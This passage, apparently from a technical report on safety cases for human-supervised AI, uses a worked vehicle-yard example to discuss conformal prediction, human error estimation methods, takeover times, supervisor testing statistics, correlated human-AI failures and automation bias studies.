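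If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore falls at or below the cut-off at least 99% of the time. This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids Adelard's objection to confidence values. A model with misleading confidence values tends to produce larger, less useful sets, but those sets still contain the true label at least 99% of the time.

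The yard could program its vehicles to brake whenever the set includes "person". Coverage of 99.9% would require at least 999 calibration images. With fewer, the cut-off position would lie beyond the end of the list, and every set would have to contain every label. The 99.9% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 999 images, there is a 5% chance that the actual coverage is below 99.7%, which means more than about 3 errors in 1,000. To be 95% confident of at most 1 error in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 images, as in the failure-free test. The guarantee also applies only to objects that the detector has found and tried to label, and many of the yard's misses may be objects it never found.

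Coverage is also an average over all inputs. If a tenth of the images are taken at night, a system with 99% coverage might achieve 99.9% by day and only 90.9% at night. If the share of night images rises to three-tenths in winter, overall coverage falls to about 97.2%, and the error rate is nearly three times the promised 1%. The developer can calibrate separately for day and night, or for people and pallets, but each group then needs enough examples of its own.

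*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes in a known way, by giving some calibration examples more weight. The yard's owner could do this for longer nights, because the fleet's records show how many encounters happen after dark. This method would not work for a new type of machine missing from the calibration images, because there would be no examples to reweight.

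## Measuring human performance

The yard's owner has written down what the supervisor must do and now needs to know how often supervisors will do it. The original figure of 1 in 100 came from a different task. The owner can estimate a new figure from published data on similar tasks, or stage AI failures and count how many the supervisors miss. Nuclear engineers have estimated human error rates for decades, and two large studies have compared their estimates with what real crews did.

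### Estimating a human error probability

Human reliability analysis predicts how often people will fail at a task without testing them on it. The analyst breaks the task into steps, takes a base error probability for each step and adjusts it for the conditions in which people will work.

SPAR-H is one widely used method, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written step-by-step guidance on it for its risk analysts. The method divides tasks into diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and action (carrying out a known procedure). The reference page *SPAR-H* gives the base probabilities of error as 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action.

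The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that each condition has multipliers for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance. Some conditions also have multipliers below 1 for when they improve performance. The multipliers below come from the method's manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005).

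SPAR-H sets the probability of failure at 1 if the time is too short for the task. This probably applies to the half second the yard's supervisor has now. Suppose the owner therefore slows the vehicles to 2 metres per second, which leaves 3.5 seconds, and three analysts then rate the same supervisor in the last hour of a night shift.

| Condition | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
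| Available time | Barely adequate, × 10 | Enough, × 1 | Enough, × 1 |
| Complexity of the diagnosis | Moderate, × 2 | Moderate, × 2 | Normal, × 1 |
| Fitness for duty | Tired, × 5 | Tired, × 5 | Normal, × 1 |
| Other five conditions | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Probability of failing to diagnose | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of failing to press the button | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Total | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 90 |

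Analyst 1's multipliers come to 100, which would turn a base probability of 0.01 into certain failure. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the result below 1:

(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × (100 − 1) + 1) ≈ 0.50

Tiredness also makes an error in the button press five times as likely, but this adds little to the total. Analyst 1 assumes the supervisor leaves enough time for the press, so only the diagnosis is short of time.

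The three analysts agree about the facts, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 45. SPAR-H's developers also had control-room events in mind, which unfold over minutes or hours. For both reasons, the owner shouldn't put any of these numbers in the safety case. The exercise is still useful because it shows that the owner needs to find out how long supervisors take to respond and how much worse they perform when tired.

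### How the predictions compared with real crews

The largest test of these methods took place in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. As the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes, 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would handle simulated accidents. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the experts assessing the predictions reviewed them before seeing the crews' results. A smaller American study followed, with four crews and nine teams of analysts.

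Crews at Halden faced an ordinary and a complicated scenario for each of two accidents. In one accident, a tube burst in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the reactor into the steam system. In the other, the reactor lost the feedwater that carries its heat away. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, which covers both studies, gives the number of crews that failed each task.

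| Study | Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Halden | Order a leaking relief valve shut off within five minutes, with the indicator wrongly showing it closed | 7 of 7 |
| Halden | Same task, with the indicator showing it open | 0 of 7 |
| Halden | Find and isolate the burst steam generator, with radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 |
| Halden | Same task in the ordinary version | 1 of 14 |
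| Halden | Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry, with two of three level gauges reading too high | 7 of 10 |
| Halden | Same task in the ordinary version | 0 of 10 |
| US | Stop the coolant pumps and start a backup pump while handling many other alarms | 4 of 4 |
| US | Isolate a burst steam generator after losing feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| US | Isolate a burst steam generator in an ordinary accident | 0 of 3 |

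In the clearest comparison, all seven crews that saw a correct relief valve indicator succeeded, and all seven that saw a false one failed. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures occurring in the second group would be about 1 in 3,400. The yard's display creates the same hazard when it labels a crouching worker "pallet, clear of path". A supervisor's error rate with accurate displays may therefore be a poor guide to their error rate when the AI presents a wrong answer as correct.

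Taken together, the analysts' estimates were higher for the harder tasks, but many were still too low for the hardest. One team put the probability of failing the relief valve task at 0.025, although every crew with the false indicator failed it. The team had assumed that a crew following the right emergency procedure would have nothing left to diagnose. For the burst-tube accidents, the teams' estimates for a single task differed by as much as a factor of 100, even after the NRC excluded the highest and lowest. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator could not be sure of a cautious estimate by requiring a particular method.

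The teams made the opposite mistake about crews that had already failed once, overestimating their chance of failing again. Seven crews started emergency cooling too late to meet the first deadline, and many analysts expected them to struggle with the next one too. One team estimated the probability of a second failure at 0.312. All seven crews succeeded, helped by more time and clearer signs of trouble.

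Reactor crews can differ widely in how they handle the same task, although analysts often assumed that detailed emergency procedures would make them behave alike. In one task, crews took an average of 5 minutes 50 seconds to lower the reactor's pressure. Times ranged from 2 minutes 22 seconds to 16 minutes 26 seconds, partly because the slowest crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a minor pump problem.

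In the American study, at least two teams applied each method, and all teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their estimates for most tasks were closer together than in the Halden study, differing by a factor of about 10 to 30, but estimates for the easiest task differed by a factor of about 1,000. The NRC found that teams using the same method broke tasks down differently, estimated times differently and drew different conclusions from the interviews. Some reached similar numbers for different reasons. The improvement may partly reflect learning, since some analysts had taken part in both studies.

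Neither study could confirm a low error probability. When none of 14 crews fails, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%. The experimenters also set stricter deadlines than most plant risk analyses use, and several crews that missed a deadline completed the task soon afterwards, so the failure counts aren't accident rates. The studies show that analysts can usually rank hard tasks above easy ones. A certifier should be much more sceptical of the probabilities analysts assign than of their rankings, especially for a hard diagnosis.

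That is a problem for AI supervision, which consists largely of diagnosis. Adelard expects operators to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise AI faults from their symptoms as they emerge. None of the tasks in the two studies involved a learned component. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reliability analysis still has little high-quality data and depends on expert judgement, even for conventional systems. Evidence on people supervising automation comes mostly from experiments on particular tasks, such as taking over a car. An analyst can use it to choose what to test in the yard, but there is no established base rate for how often people notice that a detector has missed somebody.

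### Why the average time to respond is not enough

*The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out a newer NRC approach with two separate probabilities of failure. The first is the probability that people make a mistake despite having enough time, and the second is the probability that they run out of time while doing everything correctly. The analyst estimates the second by comparing the distribution of times that people need with the time available.

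Suppose half of the yard's supervisors press the button within 0.8 seconds of a vehicle failing to brake. Suppose also that the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for response times because it allows for occasional very slow ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Then 83% of responses would take longer than the original half second, but only about 1 in 600 would take longer than 3.5 seconds. Measurements like these would settle the disagreement about whether 3.5 seconds is barely adequate, at least for alert supervisors. Tired supervisors might have many more very slow responses.

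Researchers have measured response times most extensively in automated driving. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to hand over control of a simulated car and later take it back when prompted. The drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper, and they faced no emergency or time pressure. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

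Drivers who were reading responded more slowly to requests to take back control, and their response times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton criticised other researchers for designing around the mean or median driver, and the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) also advises designers to consider the whole range of response times. The slowest times may overstate the danger in an emergency, because a driver with no reason to hurry may finish a sentence or adjust the seat first. A planned handover before a motorway exit still has to work for the slowest drivers.

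*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Average take-over times were shorter in urgent situations, when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were longer when drivers were using a handheld device or doing a visual task. The average and the standard deviation were highly correlated, so conditions that slow drivers down also tend to make their times more variable. An allowance equal to the average plus a fixed margin will therefore be least adequate in the conditions where drivers are slowest.

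The meta-analysis pooled each study's average time, so it gives less information about the slowest individuals. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual times could have been much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. A driver who took over after two seconds would therefore count as fast even if they then swerved into the next lane.

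An average can mislead, as this invented example shows. Takeover times in both rows are lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale of 0.5 for drivers watching the road and 0.6 for those reading.

| Driver's activity | Median | Average | Share slower than 10 seconds | Time that covers 99% of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 5 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 8% | 16 seconds |
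| Reading | 6 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 20% | 24 seconds |

Both averages are well within the limit of about ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows, yet one in five takeovers by a driver who is reading would come too late. If the same people are always slow, some drivers will fail most of the time, and an average over many drivers will not show this.

Giving drivers more time helps only if the car can detect the problem early enough. To give a driver 24 seconds at 70 mph, the car must detect the need for a takeover about 750 metres ahead. That is feasible for the end of a mapped route but probably not for a pallet in the road. To allow for drivers who respond slowly, Regulation 157 requires the car to act if the driver doesn't, so a late takeover there may mean an unwanted stop rather than a collision. The yard has no such fallback when its AI misses an obstacle.

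### Finding design problems before the trial

Trials with real operators are expensive, so it makes sense to find simple design problems, such as warning text that is too small, before running one. The European HAIKU project has developed a method for finding such problems while designers can still fix them cheaply. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti et al., 2024) shows how the method works on an AI assistant for airport controllers. The assistant recommends the order in which aircraft should use a single runway and updates that order when, for example, an arriving aircraft speeds up.

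A human factors specialist leads a review team with the designer, an AI developer and at least one controller who has tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. The team works through 160 questions in nine areas, including some on displays, trust, explanations and what happens when the AI fails. For each question, the team decides whether the design meets the requirement, needs to change, needs a later test or falls outside the requirement's scope. The runway assistant's reviewers noted that some controllers had missed the arrows announcing a new order during the first trial, and suggested making the arrows more visible.

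The team also draws a sequence diagram showing what the controller and the AI each do, moment by moment, and where information passes between them. It then asks what could go wrong at each step. Kirwan and colleagues used a checklist called SHELL, which prompts analysts to consider procedures, equipment, the surroundings and people. They also name STPA as an option. The analysis raised several situations that the design had to handle:

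- The connection to the display fails, so the controller keeps seeing an old runway order.
- Unannounced flying-school traffic appears, and the AI does not add it to the order.
- A new controller takes over just as the order changes. The team proposed adding a short briefing about the AI to the handover checklist.

Each analysis took between one and five days. The method had led to design changes in both projects that had used it by then, but Kirwan and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary design review. The method also depends on the team's judgement. The team marked a question about fatigue as not applicable because the assistant required no sustained performance, and a certifier might want evidence from a long shift before accepting that. The yard's owner could use the same approach to check whether supervisors notice a lost video connection. The method does not yield an error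 probability, so the trial is still needed afterwards.

### Testing users and whole control rooms

Medical device manufacturers test the finished product with its intended users, a step called human factors validation. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so at least 30 for a device used by both nurses and patients. Participants get the training they would receive in practice, often followed by a delay so that they have time to forget some of it, and then do the critical tasks without help. The manufacturer records errors and near misses and asks participants why they happened.

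If a problem affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of 15 participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. This is 79% for a problem that affects 10% of users, but only 14% for one that affects 1%. Fifteen participants are therefore enough to expose most common design faults, such as two buttons that people confuse. But if all 15 complete a task without error, the result supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 18% of users would fail.

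A small test may contain no AI errors. Suppose 15 doctors each read a different set of 50 scans with a tool that errs on average once in 1,000 scans. There is a 47% chance that the tool makes no errors during the test, in which case nobody learns whether the doctors would have caught one. The manufacturer therefore has to plant AI errors among the scans.

Nuclear regulators ask for a broader test called integrated system validation, described in the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), which comes closer to assessing the joint system. Complete crews work in a realistic simulator with the final displays, alarms, procedures and staffing. The scenarios range from normal operation to accidents with several failures at once. Before testing, the applicant sets pass/fail criteria tied to plant safety, such as starting emergency cooling before the temperature reaches a set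 limit. Observers also measure workload and how well the crew understands the plant's state, which helps to explain why a crew failed or show that it barely passed. If a crew fails a safety criterion, the applicant must find and correct the cause before the design can pass.

Such a test could include an AI assistant like any other equipment, provided that the scenarios cover the assistant's errors. The guidance predates the current interest in AI and gives no method for choosing which errors to include. Few crews are also available for testing, and if five crews all succeed in a scenario, the 95% upper limit on the share of crews that would fail is still 45%. Integrated system validation can therefore show that a control room works and uncover serious faults in it, but it cannot establish a human error probability of 1 in 100.

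### How many supervisors the yard needs to test

The yard's owner stages AI failures to measure how often supervisors miss them. Fifteen supervisors, five from the yard and ten from elsewhere, watch vehicles moving at 2 metres per second. Each faces 20 staged failures and misses none. By the formula for failure-free trials, 300 independent successes would support a miss rate of at most 1%, which is the figure required for the yard's calculation.

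The trials are not independent, because 20 results from one person reveal more about that person than about supervisors in general. Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation. At 0, one result from a supervisor does not help to predict that supervisor's next one. At 1, each supervisor either catches everything or misses everything. With m trials per person and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is approximately:

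total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 300 trials count as about 62. The 95% upper limit then rises to about 4.7%. With 100 AI misses a year, the test can't rule out the supervisors letting almost five obstacles through, when the target is one.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The owner can't estimate it from this test because nobody missed anything, so there are no differences between supervisors to measure. If the correlation were 0.5, the upper limit would be about 10%. The owner could take a value from earlier trials of a similar task, or choose a high one to be cautious.

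Testing more people helps far more than giving each person more trials. The following limits again assume a correlation of 0.2 and no misses.

| Supervisors | Staged failures each | Total trials | Effective trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 62 | 4.7% |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 72 | 4.1% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 72 | 20 | 1,440 | 300 | 1.0% |

At this correlation, fifteen supervisors can never provide more than 75 effective trials, however long the owner keeps them in the simulator. A safety case that covers only the five people now on the rota would cost less to support. The owner could test each of them on 300 staged failures and, if none missed any, put an upper bound of about 1% on each person's miss rate. Whenever a new supervisor replaced one of the five, the evidence would no longer cover that person's shift.

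Both calculations also assume that supervisors behave in the test as they do at work. Twenty failures in a two-hour session amount to one every six minutes, whereas a supervisor in the yard meets one about every 11 shifts. People who expect failures watch more closely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Their task was not vehicle supervision, so these figures can't be applied to the yard, but a rise of that size would far exceed the difference between 1% and 4.7%.

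The most realistic observation is how each supervisor responds to the first failure they see, before they know that the test contains any. Fifteen supervisors provide only 15 such observations, which at best, if nobody misses a failure, support an upper limit of 18% on the miss rate. The owner could instead insert recordings of failures into the live video on ordinary shifts, much as some airports add images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures their screeners inspect. One recording per supervisor per week would yield about 260 trials a year from the five supervisors. These trials would show how people perform on a quiet night, although the results would still cluster by person. The vehicle on the screen would have to be stationary during each recording, because the supervisor could not watch it at the same time.

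### Using a model driver as a yardstick

Some regulators avoid the variability of real people by comparing an automated system with a model of a human. The guidance for UN Regulation 157, for example, assumes a reference driver who notices a car cutting in once it has moved 0.375 metres sideways, and who begins to brake 1.15 seconds later. Deceleration takes another 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum, about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity.

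Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in ahead at 40 km/h. The gap closes by 6.4 metres before the reference driver brakes, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and by 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The reference driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is more than about 10 metres when it notices the other car, and the automated system must avoid one too. The guidance treats collisions at shorter distances as unpreventable.

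Every manufacturer can run this calculation and get the same answer, which is a considerable advantage over recruiting drivers. But the result depends on the chosen response time, so whoever sets the parameters also decides what standard of driving society should expect. If the reference driver took one second longer to respond, it would need a gap of about 15.5 metres, and the automated car could pass despite colliding in cases that the current model counts as preventable.

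Waymo's researchers use a reference model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at their phones. NIEON's response time varies with how quickly the situation becomes surprising. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) simulated reconstructed fatal crashes in which the automated car had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The result comes from simulation, and the researchers worked for the company whose system they were testing.

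The yard's owner could set a similar standard for the AI by requiring it to brake for any obstacle that an attentive driver on board would have avoided. The owner could not use that standard to estimate the supervisor's error rate, because it assumes a driver who never gets tired or looks at another screen.

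## Estimating how often the AI and the human fail together

The yard's owner now has a miss rate for the AI and a much less certain one for the supervisor, but the safety target limits how often both miss the same obstacle. If the AI misses 100 of the year's 100,000 obstacles and the supervisor working alone would miss 1,000, the supervisor's 1,000 might include all of the AI's 100 or none of them. Anywhere from 0 to 100 obstacles a year could therefore go unhandled. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1 a year, but the owner needs a reason to believe that figure over the others.

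### From two miss rates to one

One version of the calculation is true by definition:

joint failure rate = AI's miss rate × conditional miss rate

The first version requires no assumption about how the AI's errors relate to the supervisor's, but the owner can estimate the conditional miss rate only by watching supervisors deal with obstacles that the AI has missed. A second version explains why that rate may be much higher than the supervisor's ordinary miss rate.

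Divide the encounters into situations, such as good and poor light. Let p(x) be the share of encounters in situation x, a(x) the AI's miss rate there and h(x) the supervisor's. Suppose that within any one situation the two fail independently, so that knowing whether the AI missed an obstacle gives no clue to whether the supervisor will. Then:

joint failure rate = Σ p(x) × a(x) × h(x) = (average of a) × (average of h) + covariance of a and h

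The covariance measures whether the two failure rates rise and fall together from one situation to another. It is positive if situations that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for the supervisor too. If it is negative, each tends to do well where the other does badly, and they fail together less often than the product of their average rates implies. That product is correct only when the covariance is zero.

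Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller derived this result for pairs of computer programs in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They showed that if two teams find the same inputs difficult, their programs will fail together more often than they would if the failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. Engineers had hoped that having the teams work separately would make the failures independent.

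Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, extended the approach to a person and a machine. Their case was breast screening, in which a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool marks suspicious areas on X-ray images and a reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. They doubted that the reader's performance would stay the same whatever the tool did, so they also proposed a model without that assumption:

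P(reader fails) = P(reader fails, given that the tool succeeds) × P(tool succeeds) + P(reader fails, given that the tool fails) × P(tool fails)

The estimate for the yard needs only the second product, the chance that the AI fails multiplied by the chance that the human fails when it does, because the vehicle has already braked if the AI succeeds. Cancer screening needs both products, because a reader can dismiss a cancer that the tool has marked correctly.

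Their example uses invented but realistic numbers to show which improvements to the tool would help most. Nine in ten cancers are easy to detect. The tool misses 7% of these, and the reader misses 18% when the tool has failed and 14% when it has worked. The tool misses 41% of the difficult cancers, for which the reader's miss rates are 90% and 40%. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the tool's miss rate on easy cancers by 90% would lower this only to 18.7%, because the reader detects almost as many of them when the tool fails. The same improvement on the rarer, difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. Even a perfect tool would leave it at 16.6%, unless the readers' own miss rates also changed.

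### The yard in poor light

Suppose 1% of the yard's encounters happen in poor light, when low sun or dusk degrades the camera picture that both the AI and the supervisor use.

| | Good light | Poor light | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters a year | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| AI's miss rate | 0.02% | 8% | 0.10% |
| Supervisor's miss rate | 0.76% | 25% | 1.00% |
| Obstacles the AI misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
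| Obstacles both miss | 0.15 | 20 | 20 |

The average miss rates match the yard's original test results of 1 in 1,000 for the AI and 1 in 100 for the supervisor. Yet both miss the same obstacle 20 times a year, or 2 in 10,000, which is twenty times the target. The product of the averages accounts for one of these 20 misses and the covariance for the other 19. The supervisor misses about 20% of the obstacles that the AI misses, because four-fifths of the AI's misses happen in light that also makes the supervisor more likely to miss.

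Halving the AI's misses in poor light would mean ten fewer missed obstacles a year, although only one encounter in a hundred happens in poor light. The same improvement in good light would barely change the total.

The calculation works only if the owner groups the encounters by conditions that affect how often the AI and the supervisor miss obstacles. Grouping them by day of the week would give a covariance near zero and a falsely reassuring answer. Even grouping them by light may be too coarse. Suppose that half of the poor-light encounters involve low sun, when the AI misses 15% and the supervisor 45%, and half happen at dusk, when they miss 1% and 5%. The averages for poor light are still 8% and 25%, but the number of obstacles that both miss rises from 20 to 34. Strigini and colleagues warn that it will often be difficult to be confident that the cases in a group are similar enough.

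### What over-reliance adds

So far we have assumed that the supervisor's miss rate in each light is the same with or without the AI, but over-reliance raises it. Suppose that supervisors used to the AI overlook 1.52% of its misses in good light and 40% in poor light. The number of unhandled obstacles then rises from 20 to 32 a year. Better training might remove the extra 12, but a supervisor with no over-reliance would still leave 20 unhandled.

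Testers can separate the two effects by having people judge the same cases with and without the AI. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes such a comparison, which the researchers made because their first results surprised them. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms along with a CAD tool's output. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had deliberately included 20 in which the tool had missed it. The tool had marked nothing in nine of those 20 sets and only the wrong places in the other 11.

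The readers recalled 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers gave the same images to 19 other readers without the tool's output.

| Tool's output | Cancers | Correct decisions, readers with the tool | Correct decisions, readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only other areas marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |

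The figures in the right-hand column drop because cancers that are hard for the tool to detect also tend to be hard for readers. Readers who never saw the tool's output missed 54% of the cancers it had left unmarked and 10% of those it had marked correctly. Readers with the tool missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, and the extra 25 percentage points suggest over-reliance.

Some of that gap may come from differences between the readers, because the researchers could not randomly assign them to the two studies. Six of the cancers were also probably undetectable on the films. Without those six, readers made correct decisions on 33% of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it, so most of the gap remains. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers took an unmarked image as a sign that the patient was healthy. This is not unreasonable, since the tool puts an average of two marks on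 each case and an unmarked image is therefore informative, but the designers never intended the tool to be used this way.

Other experimenters have studied over-reliance by inventing the AI's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The experimenters chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the errors, unlike a real system's, did not necessarily fall on difficult images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the study measures responses to supposed AI advice rather than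 to a deployed tool.

False alarms can also mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without the AI findings but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

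Experience also mattered in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while the accuracy of advanced residents stayed about the same. But *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) found that CAD helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases and hindered those who were better. The yard's owner therefore can't assume that the AI won't hinder the best supervisors.

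### A calculation that assumes independence

Some writers still multiply the two failure rates. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI can still be useful as a second check, in response to a benchmark whose developers judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 40%, Radpour calculates that 8% of hazards (20% × 40%) get past both, so the laboratory catches 92% instead of 80%.

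If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Suppose half of the hazards are subtle, and the researcher misses 35% of these and the AI 70%, while on the obvious half they miss 5% and 10%. Their overall rates are the same as before, but if their errors are independent within each half, both miss 12.5% of hazards. The share that gets through also depends on what the researcher does with the AI's warnings. If errors are independent across all hazards but the researcher acts on only 60% of the valid warnings about hazards they had overlooked, 12.8% of hazards get through.

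Radpour recognises both problems, describing correlated errors as the most dangerous regime and noting that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts. But the paper asserts, without providing measurements, that an advisory AI's errors remain "largely uncorrelated" with lapses of human attention. An AI doesn't get tired, which is a good reason to expect some independence, but that reason doesn't apply when a hazard is hard to recognise from the information that both the AI and the human have.

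Multiplying the AI's and the researcher's miss rates would be justified if the researcher inspected the experiment before seeing the AI's output and then acted on every valid warning, and if the hazards the AI misses were no harder for the researcher to spot than the rest. A laboratory could enforce the order of inspection, and it could measure how often researchers act on valid warnings and whether they find the hazards the AI misses harder to spot. The exact joint miss rate matters for a safety case with a numerical target, but not for the broader argument, because even at 12.5% the pair misses far fewer hazards than the researcher alone.

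### Whether the pair does better than its better member

Radpour's laboratory and the yard both benefit from a second check because either member of the pair can prevent the harm. In many human-AI pairs, the person instead chooses between their own answer and the AI's, and may choose badly.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely explanation is that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to ignore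 the AI.

These are averages over whole tasks, many of them unrelated to safety, so they don't predict a conditional miss rate. But they are evidence against assuming that a person who can overrule an AI must make it safer. While a vehicle in the yard is moving, the supervisor can only add braking. The meta-analysis is relevant when the supervisor restarts a vehicle against the AI's judgement, because that decision could make the system less safe.

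Training the AI to be good where people are bad would make the covariance negative, but it could also make people less likely to take the AI's advice. In the model in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026), people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability that depends on how often it has agreed with them in the cases where they felt confident. If the AI contradicts a doctor in 30% of those cases, the doctor takes its advice in only 70% of the uncertain ones. An AI trained only to help with the uncertain cases may do poorly on the others, which would make people less likely to follow it when they are unsure.

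Amin and colleagues propose using two models, one that agrees with people where they are confident and one that helps where they are not. They report team accuracy up to 9% higher than with a single standard model, on a benchmark built from recorded human accuracy and confidence. The first model should concern a certifier because people are sometimes confidently wrong, and an AI that agrees with them in those cases adds to the joint failures.

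### Combining or delegating predictions

Designers can also take the choice away from the person, either by merging the person's and the AI's answers into one output or by sending each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right. If the system states a probability with its output, a certifier will want to know whether its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match what happens. For example, nine in ten of the cases it rates at 90% should turn out as predicted. Calibration depends on how the cases are grouped. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated over the year but probably not within each season.

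In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) consider an AI and a person who are each calibrated for some grouping of the cases. They prove that two existing ways of merging the answers can preserve the AI's calibration but, under fairly general conditions, lose the person's. The person gives only a single answer, such as "clear", so the merged system has no information about how confident they were.

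One of the methods records how often the person gives each answer for each true state of affairs, then uses Bayes' rule to update the AI's probability. Suppose that the AI gives a 10% chance of an obstacle, which is accurate in either light, and that the supervisor, who never raises a false alarm, answers "clear". With the supervisor's average miss rate of 1%, the updated chance of an obstacle is:

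(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.11%

In good light, the supervisor's true miss rate is 0.76% and the chance that the AI and the supervisor both fail is 0.08%, so the stated figure slightly overstates the risk. In poor light, the chance that both fail is 2.7%, about 24 times the stated figure.

This method also assumes that the person's answer and the AI's are independent once the true state is fixed. If both judge from the same picture, the method counts the same evidence twice and its merged predictions become overconfident. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the method on nearly 29,000 classifications of images by 145 people. The best-calibrated version of the AI never produced the best merged predictions. When they simulated a person who saw only a patient's age, sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the AI saw only the image, better calibration of the AI improved the merged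 predictions.

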